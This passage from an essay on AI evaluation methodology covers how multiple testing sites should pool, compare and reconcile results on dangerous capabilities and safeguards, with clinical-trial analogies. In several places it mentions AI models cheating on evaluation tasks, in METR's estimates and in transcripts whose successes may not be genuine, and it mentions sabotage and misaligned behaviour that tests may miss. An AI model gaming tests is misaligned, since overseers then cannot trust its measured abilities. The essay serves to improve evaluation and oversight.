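For the last of these findings, the exercise's statistical analysis found that Model E got worse and Model F did not, but its summary of key findings swaps the two models. The summary is probably wrong. A separate analysis of success rates also identifies Model E, and a third found that Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Model F also had other settings that limited how random its output could become, which would explain why temperature affected it less.

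A more important question is whether the analysis could distinguish the effect of a setting from the effect of the site that tested it. Its description lists terms for tokens, tools, prompts, temperature, the AI model and the task, but none for the site. Nor do Seah and colleagues say which site ran which settings. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Site X | Site Y |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 54% |
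| Higher temperature | Not run | 50% |

The higher temperature seems to lower the result by seven points compared with the average baseline of 57%, but the drop is four points compared with site Y's own baseline. The other three points are a site effect. If site Y had not run the baseline, the apparent drop would be ten points, and nobody could tell how much of it came from the site.

If all three sites ran the shared baseline in full, analysts should be able to separate the effect of the site from the effect of the setting by adding a term for the site. Each site's baseline would then serve the same purpose as a reference model. Without that term, a site effect could look like an effect of temperature, or hide a real effect of the prompt. This approach assumes that the site effect is the same for every setting, which the sites could check by running at least one variation at two sites. The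 published findings may well be right, but they are weaker evidence than three sites could have provided.

Faults in the test environment are another reason for caution. A keyword search of the Intercode logs found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the sandbox could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four failures in ten.

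A keyword match does not prove that the fault caused the failure, and a better agent might have found a way round it. But there are enough matches to affect the comparison. In the baseline runs for the prompt comparison, Model E solved 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and Model F solved 56.5%. If the same shares applied to these runs and every failure with signs of a fault had been a success, the figures would be about 72% and 74%, putting Model F ahead. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that a faulty environment can hurt one model far more than another. When it does, comparing the models at the same site does not remove the error.

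### Averages and worst cases

Even an accurate average can be the wrong measure. If one of five sites gets a model to produce instructions for a dangerous weapon, and an expert confirms that they would work, the average success rate is 20%. But as with the red teams, the one success shows that the model can produce working instructions, even though the other four sites failed. Their failures may indicate how much skill it takes to obtain them.

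Failures to find a dangerous ability are weaker evidence than successes because, as NAAIMES warns, evaluators may underestimate a model if their elicitation is poor. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability and that, if it does, each site has a 30% chance of finding it. One confirmed success raises the chance that the model has the ability to 100%, while four independent failures lower it to 19%. If all four sites used the same prompts, and so effectively made a single attempt, their failures lower it only to 41%.

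Averages also hide variation between attempts and between scaffolds. In the cybersecurity exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. An attacker who can try ten times needs only one attempt to work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a similar pattern across scaffolds on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved by at least one scaffold, so choosing the best scaffold for each task would give a score of 100%.

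Taking the best result can overstate a model's ability. If four scaffolds each solve half of the tasks at random, at least one will solve any given task 94% of the time. An attacker benefits only if they can easily tell which attempt worked. A claimed success may also result from an error by the judge model or from cheating. If each of five sites has a 2% chance of such a false alarm, the chance of at least one is almost 10%. So another site should repeat the successful run, or experts should check its transcript, before the centre reports the ability as confirmed.

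How to combine the results therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Result to report |
|---|---|
| How often does an ordinary user get a harmful answer? | Average rate, with the variation between sites |
| Is the new model more capable than the last one? | Pooled difference within sites |
| Can the model do this dangerous task at all? | Best confirmed result, with the effort it took |
| Do the safeguards work in every language? | Each language separately, with the worst one named |

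### When no site finds a failure

Sometimes no site observes a failure. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* in each attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is close to 3/*n*. A site with no failures in 300 attempts therefore has an upper bound of about 1%. Pooling five such sites gives 1,500 attempts and lowers the bound to 0.2%.

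The lower bound applies everywhere only if all 1,500 attempts are comparable, as if the sites had drawn them at random from one large collection. *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches* points out that adding up patients from different trials likewise assumes that the underlying risk is the same in all of them, which is rarely true.

If the risk differs between sites, 0.2% is still a fair bound on the average of the five rates, as long as the attempts are independent, but the rate at any one site could be higher. For example, the safeguard might fail 1% of the time in Swahili and never in the other four languages. The average would then be 0.2%, and there would be about a 5% chance that nobody saw a failure, so the relevant bound for a Swahili speaker is still 1%.

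Pooling adds less information when sites repeat the same prompts. If all five sites use the same 300 prompts and the model nearly always answers a prompt in the same way, the 1,200 attempts from the other four sites add almost nothing about other prompts, and the bound for a new prompt stays near 1%. If the outcomes of the same prompt at different sites have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 attempts provide as much information as about 500 independent ones, which gives a bound of about 0.6%. If there are no failures, sites cannot estimate this correlation from their results and would have to take it from earlier tests. Different prompts can also be too similar. Three hundred rewordings of ten attacks are closer to ten independent prompts than to 300. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) distinguishes the number of problems in a test from the number of independent sources behind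 them.

The scoring has to be reliable too. In the Japanese part of the multilingual exercise, humans rejected 30 answers from one model, and the judge model flagged only 11 of them. At that detection rate, a bound of 0.2% on the rate of flagged failures becomes a bound of about 0.5% on the actual failure rate.

Comparing the new model with a reference model helps little here. Deeks and colleagues note that studies in which nobody has the event give no information about the ratio of risks. If neither model fails at any site, the results can't show whether the new model is ten times safer than the reference or ten times more dangerous.

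Even a valid bound of 0.2% may not be reassuring. A service that receives a million requests of the tested kind every day could still produce up to 2,000 harmful answers a day. The bound also holds only if users' prompts resemble the tested ones, and an attacker will look for prompts that nobody has tested.

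## When sites disagree

Pooling formulas measure how much sites disagree, but they don't show why. If one site finds that a model can carry out a working cyberattack and another finds that it can't, averaging the results won't help, and someone has to find out why they differ. The best method depends on the kind of disagreement.

### Four kinds of disagreement

| Kind | Example | What can settle it |
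|---|---|---|
| A mistake at one site | A script marks correct answers as wrong | Reading the logs and repairing the fault |
| Different permitted settings | One site allows ten times as many tokens per attempt | Running both settings at the same site |
| Different ideas of what to measure | Only one site counts a success that involved cheating | A decision about the question, after which either score can come from the same logs |
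| Different judgements of acceptable risk | Two sites agree that a model would help one novice in fifty to make a weapon, but only one of them would release it | Nothing the sites can measure |

Repeating the same test won't settle any of these disagreements, because it only reduces differences due to chance. A site with a faulty script will get the same wrong score again. New kinds of data, such as logs or runs with another site's settings, can settle the first two. For the last, better data can narrow the range of plausible risks, but people can still disagree about how much risk to accept.

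Different settings can produce large differences in results without anyone having made a mistake. The research institute Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Choices about what to measure can produce even larger differences. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating (METR, 2026). The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to the technology news site eWeek (2026). Running more attempts would not show which figure to use. Someone who wants to know what the model can do within the rules needs the lower figure.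 The higher one is also beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

A single dispute can include several kinds of disagreement. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among its objections was that Anthropic had written that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that the lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. Anthropic could correct the misreported result by changing a sentence, but it would need a new survey to fix the answer options.

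### Adjudication and interaction tests

Queries and audits help a trial's coordinating centre find mistakes in a hospital's data. They don't settle disagreements between doctors about what accurate records show, such as whether a patient was hospitalised for heart failure or pneumonia. An adjudication panel decides these cases by applying written criteria without knowing which treatment the patient received. A panel that knew might favour the new drug in unclear cases.

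A panel reviewing AI evaluations would read disputed transcripts without knowing which site or model produced them. Hiding this is harder than in medicine, since a model may mention its own name or have a recognisable style. Someone outside the panel would have to remove the names, and panel members could record whether they had still guessed the model.

Trials also test for treatment-by-centre interaction, where the treatment's effect differs between centres. Centres can have different results without an interaction. In CRASH-2, a trial of a drug for severe bleeding, death rates varied significantly between countries and centres, but the drug's effect did not. In AI evaluation, the equivalent of an interaction is a disagreement between sites about how far one model is ahead of another. If one site scores both models five points lower than the others do, there is no interaction.

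ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the international edition of the E9 guideline, recommends testing a drug's overall effect with a statistical model that has no term for treatment-by-centre interaction, the variation in the drug's effect between centres. Sohzu, Omori and Yoshimura (2001) point out in *Quantitative Evaluation of the Methods to Deal with the Treatment-by-Centre Interaction* that analysts used to test for this interaction first. E9 still advises investigators to examine how the effect varies and, if it varies a lot, to search hard for an explanation in the patients or in how the trial was run.

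An interaction test easily misses real differences. If a trial has two equal halves, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. The trial would need four times as many patients to detect a difference as large as the overall effect.

### The TOPCAT trial

TOPCAT is a well-known example of a multicentre trial whose results differed by region. It tested the drug spironolactone at 233 sites in six countries, in 3,445 people with heart failure whose hearts still pumped out a nearly normal share of their blood with each beat (Pitt, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2014, *Spironolactone for Heart Failure with Preserved Ejection Fraction*). The main outcome was death from cardiovascular causes, a cardiac arrest the patient survived, or a hospital stay for heart failure.

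Over an average of 3.3 years, 18.6% of the patients on spironolactone and 20.4% of those on placebo had at least one of these events. The hazard ratio, which is roughly the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it, was 0.89. Its 95% interval ran from 0.77 to 1.04, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The investigators then compared the regions:

| | Americas | Russia and Georgia |
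|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,767 | 1,678 |
| Had the main outcome, on spironolactone | 27.3% | 9.3% |
| Had the main outcome, on placebo | 31.8% | 8.4% |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 0.82 (0.69–0.98) | 1.10 (0.79–1.51) |
| High potassium, on spironolactone | 25.2% | 11.8% |
| High potassium, on placebo | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Off the study drug at eight months, according to site records | 21.7% | 7.3% |

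Spironolactone therefore seemed to work in the Americas alone. The first argument for setting aside the results from Russia and Georgia is that some patients there may not have had heart failure. Allowing for the length of follow-up, patients on placebo in the Americas had events more than five times as often as those in Russia and Georgia. Most patients in Russia and Georgia had entered the trial because of an earlier hospital stay for heart failure, and the adjudication panel reviewed outcomes but not these earlier stays.

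Some patients also seem not to have taken the drug. Spironolactone raises potassium, but potassium hardly rose in Russia and Georgia. In *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT*, de Denus, O'Meara and colleagues later looked for canrenone, which the body makes from spironolactone. They could not detect it in 30% of patients assigned to the drug in Russia, compared with 3% in the United States and Canada. The site records had suggested that patients in Russia and Georgia were the more reliable ones. In MDedge's *More TOPCAT flaws back spironolactone's HFpEF efficacy*, the cardiologist Barry Greenberg found the results from the Americas persuasive and was ready to exclude those from Russia and Georgia.

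The case for counting every patient is that the investigators compared the regions after seeing a disappointing result. Trials offer many ways to divide patients, and a difference can appear in one of them by chance. Pitt and colleagues had planned 22 subgroup analyses. If these were independent and there were no real differences, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 68%. The difference between the two regions' hazard ratios was also not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

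That last argument is weak, because the test would have had only about an 18% chance of finding a significant difference even if the drug had worked in the Americas as well as it seemed to and had done nothing in Russia and Georgia. However, missed pills do not fully explain the gap. If 30% of patients in Russia and Georgia took no spironolactone, a true hazard ratio of 0.82 would weaken only to about 0.87, still well below the region's 1.10. The rest could be chance, since 0.87 is well inside the region's confidence interval.

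The blood tests are the best reason to doubt the Russian results, because they do not depend on whether patients did well. But the samples came from 206 North American and 160 Russian patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch, so they are little help in judging the Georgian results, and most of the Russians assigned to the drug had taken it. The fairest course is to keep the overall result as the main one, report each region's result beside it and test the drug again. SPIRIT-HF, a later trial with 730 patients, found no significant benefit from spironolactone, and it found more hospital stays and adverse events with the drug, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds No Significant Benefit of Spironolactone in HFpEF or HFmrEF*. SPIRIT-HF was much smaller than the American part of TOPCAT, but it weakens the case for excluding Russia and Georgia.

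AI evaluators need an equivalent of the blood test, because a site may report that it gave the model a command line even though every command in its logs failed. Sites should agree on such checks, and on which results would exclude a site, before anyone sees the scores.

### OpenAI, Epoch AI and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own result of about 10% for the released model (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

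BusinessGhana quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or different problems. The earlier version of the test had 180 problems, and the version Epoch used had 290. Candid.Technology adds that the high score probably came from a version of o3 with more computing power than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI's research chief had said at the time that it used "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch's, so the two organisations disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

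| Explanation | Would shared logs have settled it? |
|---|---|
| Different problems | Yes, by comparing scores on the problems that both used |
| More computing power | Partly; logs would show the tokens and attempts per problem, but not how much they helped |
| Better scaffold | Partly; somebody would have to run both scaffolds with the same budget |
| Different version of the model | Logs would identify the version, but Epoch would need access to rerun it |

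Even without logs, a simple calculation suggests that the change of problems could explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the larger set of 290 included all 180 and the model solved none of the others, it would still score about 16%.

The two organisations could easily have compared results problem by problem. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to all but 50 of them, with their solutions. That access also means a model could have trained on the problems, and test logs can't show whether it did. The 50 withheld problems could help, because a model that could really solve 25% of such problems would have less than a 1% chance of solving five or fewer of the 50.

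### ARC Prize and OpenAI in 2026

A dispute in 2026 came closer to being resolved. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which a model must work out the rules itself and use few moves. ARC Prize, which runs it, gave every model the same basic scaffold, or harness, and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

OpenAI's staff read some of the model's attempts and found two problems with the harness, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gave only the combined effect of the two changes, so it isn't clear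 how much each contributed.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general settings available to every user were acceptable, but software made for the benchmark was not. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but accepted this as long as they clearly reported the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

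When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, among others:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 80 points, so no fixed correction could convert one score into the other. Transcripts and reruns showed why the scores differed, but not which one was right. ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models under identical conditions and the other to measure how well each model does with the features its developer designed for it. It now publishes both results, though the higher score would matter more for a dangerous ability.

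Publishing both scores did not prevent confusion. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW had made the same comparison in its earlier coverage.

### A procedure for reconciling results

These cases suggest how sites in a joint evaluation could handle a large gap between their scores. Suppose site A reports 52% and site B reports 61% on the same 100 items, each run five times.

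1. *Freeze and exchange the results.* Each site files its scores, logs and code with the coordinating centre before it sees anyone else's. The centre then releases them to all the sites at once. After this point, nobody can replace an original score.
2. *Rerun a common subset.* Both sites run 40 randomly chosen items five more times with unchanged code. If the gap disappears, it may have come from chance or a temporary fault. The sites should also read transcripts of the items on which they differ most, but should not estimate the gap from those items, which will tend to differ less the next time by chance alone.
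3. *Swap code.* Each site runs the other's code on the same 40 items. If the code turns out to matter, the sites exchange one part at a time, such as the prompt, the token limit or the parser.
4. *Adjudicate disputed transcripts blind.* Three people who do not know the site or model score each disputed transcript separately, then discuss the ones on which they differ. The centre mixes in some undisputed transcripts, so that the panel can also catch mistakes that both sites made.
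5. *Report the original, corrected and unresolved figures.* The report explains every correction and gives the number of cases that the panel could not decide.

The swap might give these scores on the 40 items:

| | A's machines | B's machines |
|---|---|---|
| A's code | 51% | 53% |
| B's code | 60% | 62% |

B's code raises the score by nine points on either set of machines, while B's machines raise it by two points with either code. With a run standard deviation of 30 points, as assumed before, each difference has a standard error of about two points. The code therefore explains the gap, and the machines may make no difference.

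Suppose the sites then find that A's parser rejected 40 correct answers among its 500 attempts, and that the panel cannot decide whether ten of each site's successes were genuine. The final report would give:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 52% | 61% |
| Corrected score | 60% | 61% |
| Range if undecided successes count as failures or successes | 58–60% | 59–61% |

The rerun and the swap take 800 attempts, which cost about $4,000 at the earlier price of $5 each. If a site is a developer that must not see the items or another site's techniques, the centre can run the swapped code itself.

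When a result is corrected, the original figure should stay visible, because readers can't judge a correction they don't know about. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for Astra after publication, and that a journalist at Fortune found the changes by comparing archived copies. One hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Such changes can have innocent reasons, but a dated list of corrections would have made them easy to check.

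### Checking the sites that agree

Investigating only the site whose result stands out can miss the error. If four sites use the same faulty parser and the fifth does not, the fifth is the outlier even though it is the only one that is right. An investigation confined to that site might even lead it to adopt the faulty parser.

Selective checking also distorts the average when faults are independent. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of a fault that raises its score by ten points and a 10% chance of one that lowers it by ten points. These errors cancel out on average. If the centre checks low scores and repairs every fault it finds, but accepts high scores unchecked, the joint result will on average be one point too high. If it checks only alarming results, a dangerous model will tend to look safer than it is.

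Anthropic surveyed 16 employees and followed up with the five whose first answers implied a higher risk. Nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misunderstood the question and understated the risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* warned that following up this way could bias the answers towards lower risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and classed the problem as minor.

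The centre should therefore investigate the outlier and at least one randomly chosen site from those that agree. If all the agreeing sites share a fault, checking any one of them thoroughly can reveal it. If only one of four has a fault, a single random check has a 25% chance of picking that site, so the centre should also read a few transcripts from every site. The teams in the 2024 pilot similarly read one another's transcripts instead of only Singapore's.

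### Decision rules and their errors

Some disagreements remain after all this, and someone may still have to decide whether to treat the model as dangerous. The table compares several rules for making that decision with five sites, assuming that each site independently misses a real danger 40% of the time and wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time.

| Rule | Misses a real danger | Raises a false alarm |
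|---|---|---|
| Rely on one site | 40% | 5% |
| Majority: at least three sites raise an alarm | 32% | 0.1% |
| Average: the mean score passes the usual threshold | 29% | 0.01% |
| Most cautious site: any alarm is enough | 1% | 23% |
| Confirmed finding prevails: any alarm is enough if a further check confirms it | 2% | 2% |

The row for the average also assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread at every site. The last row assumes that the check confirms 90% of real findings and 10% of false ones.

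A majority vote is a poor rule for detecting dangerous abilities. It almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses nearly a third of real dangers, because a minority of skilled sites can find an ability that the rest overlook. Averaging the sites' scores does little better at the usual threshold. A lower threshold could bring both error rates below 2%, but only if all the sites' scores vary around the same value. That is unlikely if one site has discovered a technique that the others lack.

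Following the most cautious site catches nearly every dangerous model but raises many false alarms. If ten of every 100 models are dangerous, this rule would flag about 30 models, of which 20 would be safe. A rule requiring confirmation would flag about 12, of which two would be safe. On these figures, the extra caution is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is at least 175 times as bad as a false alarm, which it could be if the model might cause a catastrophe.

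Sites can combine the two rules by restricting the model as soon as any site raises an alarm, for instance by delaying its release, and lifting the restriction if the check does not confirm the finding. This works only if the check is quick and its standard of proof is reasonable. A developer should not be able to get its model released simply by waiting.

These figures all assume that the sites' errors are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is one that all five sites' methods overlook, and that each site otherwise misses it 25% of the time. Each site still misses 40% of dangers overall, but all five miss a danger 20% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. No decision rule can recover a finding that no site made, so using different methods would help more here than adding a sixth site.

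### Who decides, and how to publish dissent

Different people should settle different kinds of disagreement. The blinded panel should decide what happened in a transcript, and the coordinating centre should decide whether a site followed the protocol. The sites should agree on what to measure before they begin. Whoever has the authority to restrict the model, such as a government, should decide whether a risk is acceptable. If that is still the developer, it should have to explain publicly why it disagrees with a confirmed finding.

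METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are a useful model for written dissent. In its review of the February risk report, METR listed the main claims and stated whether it agreed with each one, whether the analysis supported the claim and whether Anthropic explained the evidence clearly. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. METR also published two versions of the review, one on the original report and one on the revisions it expected, so readers can see which objections the revisions would remove. In its review of a separate report on sabotage, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to catch all misaligned behaviour.

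The arrangements behind these publications are a less suitable model. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review of its February report, although it neither did so nor removed anything. METR wants to limit such powers to redactions in future. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, at least states whether redacted information was important to its conclusions.

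In a joint evaluation, any site should be able to publish a dissent in the same document and on the same day as the main result, without the other sites' approval. The site should identify the finding it disputes, give its own figure and say what evidence would change its view. The summary should mention the dissent, since many readers will read nothing else.
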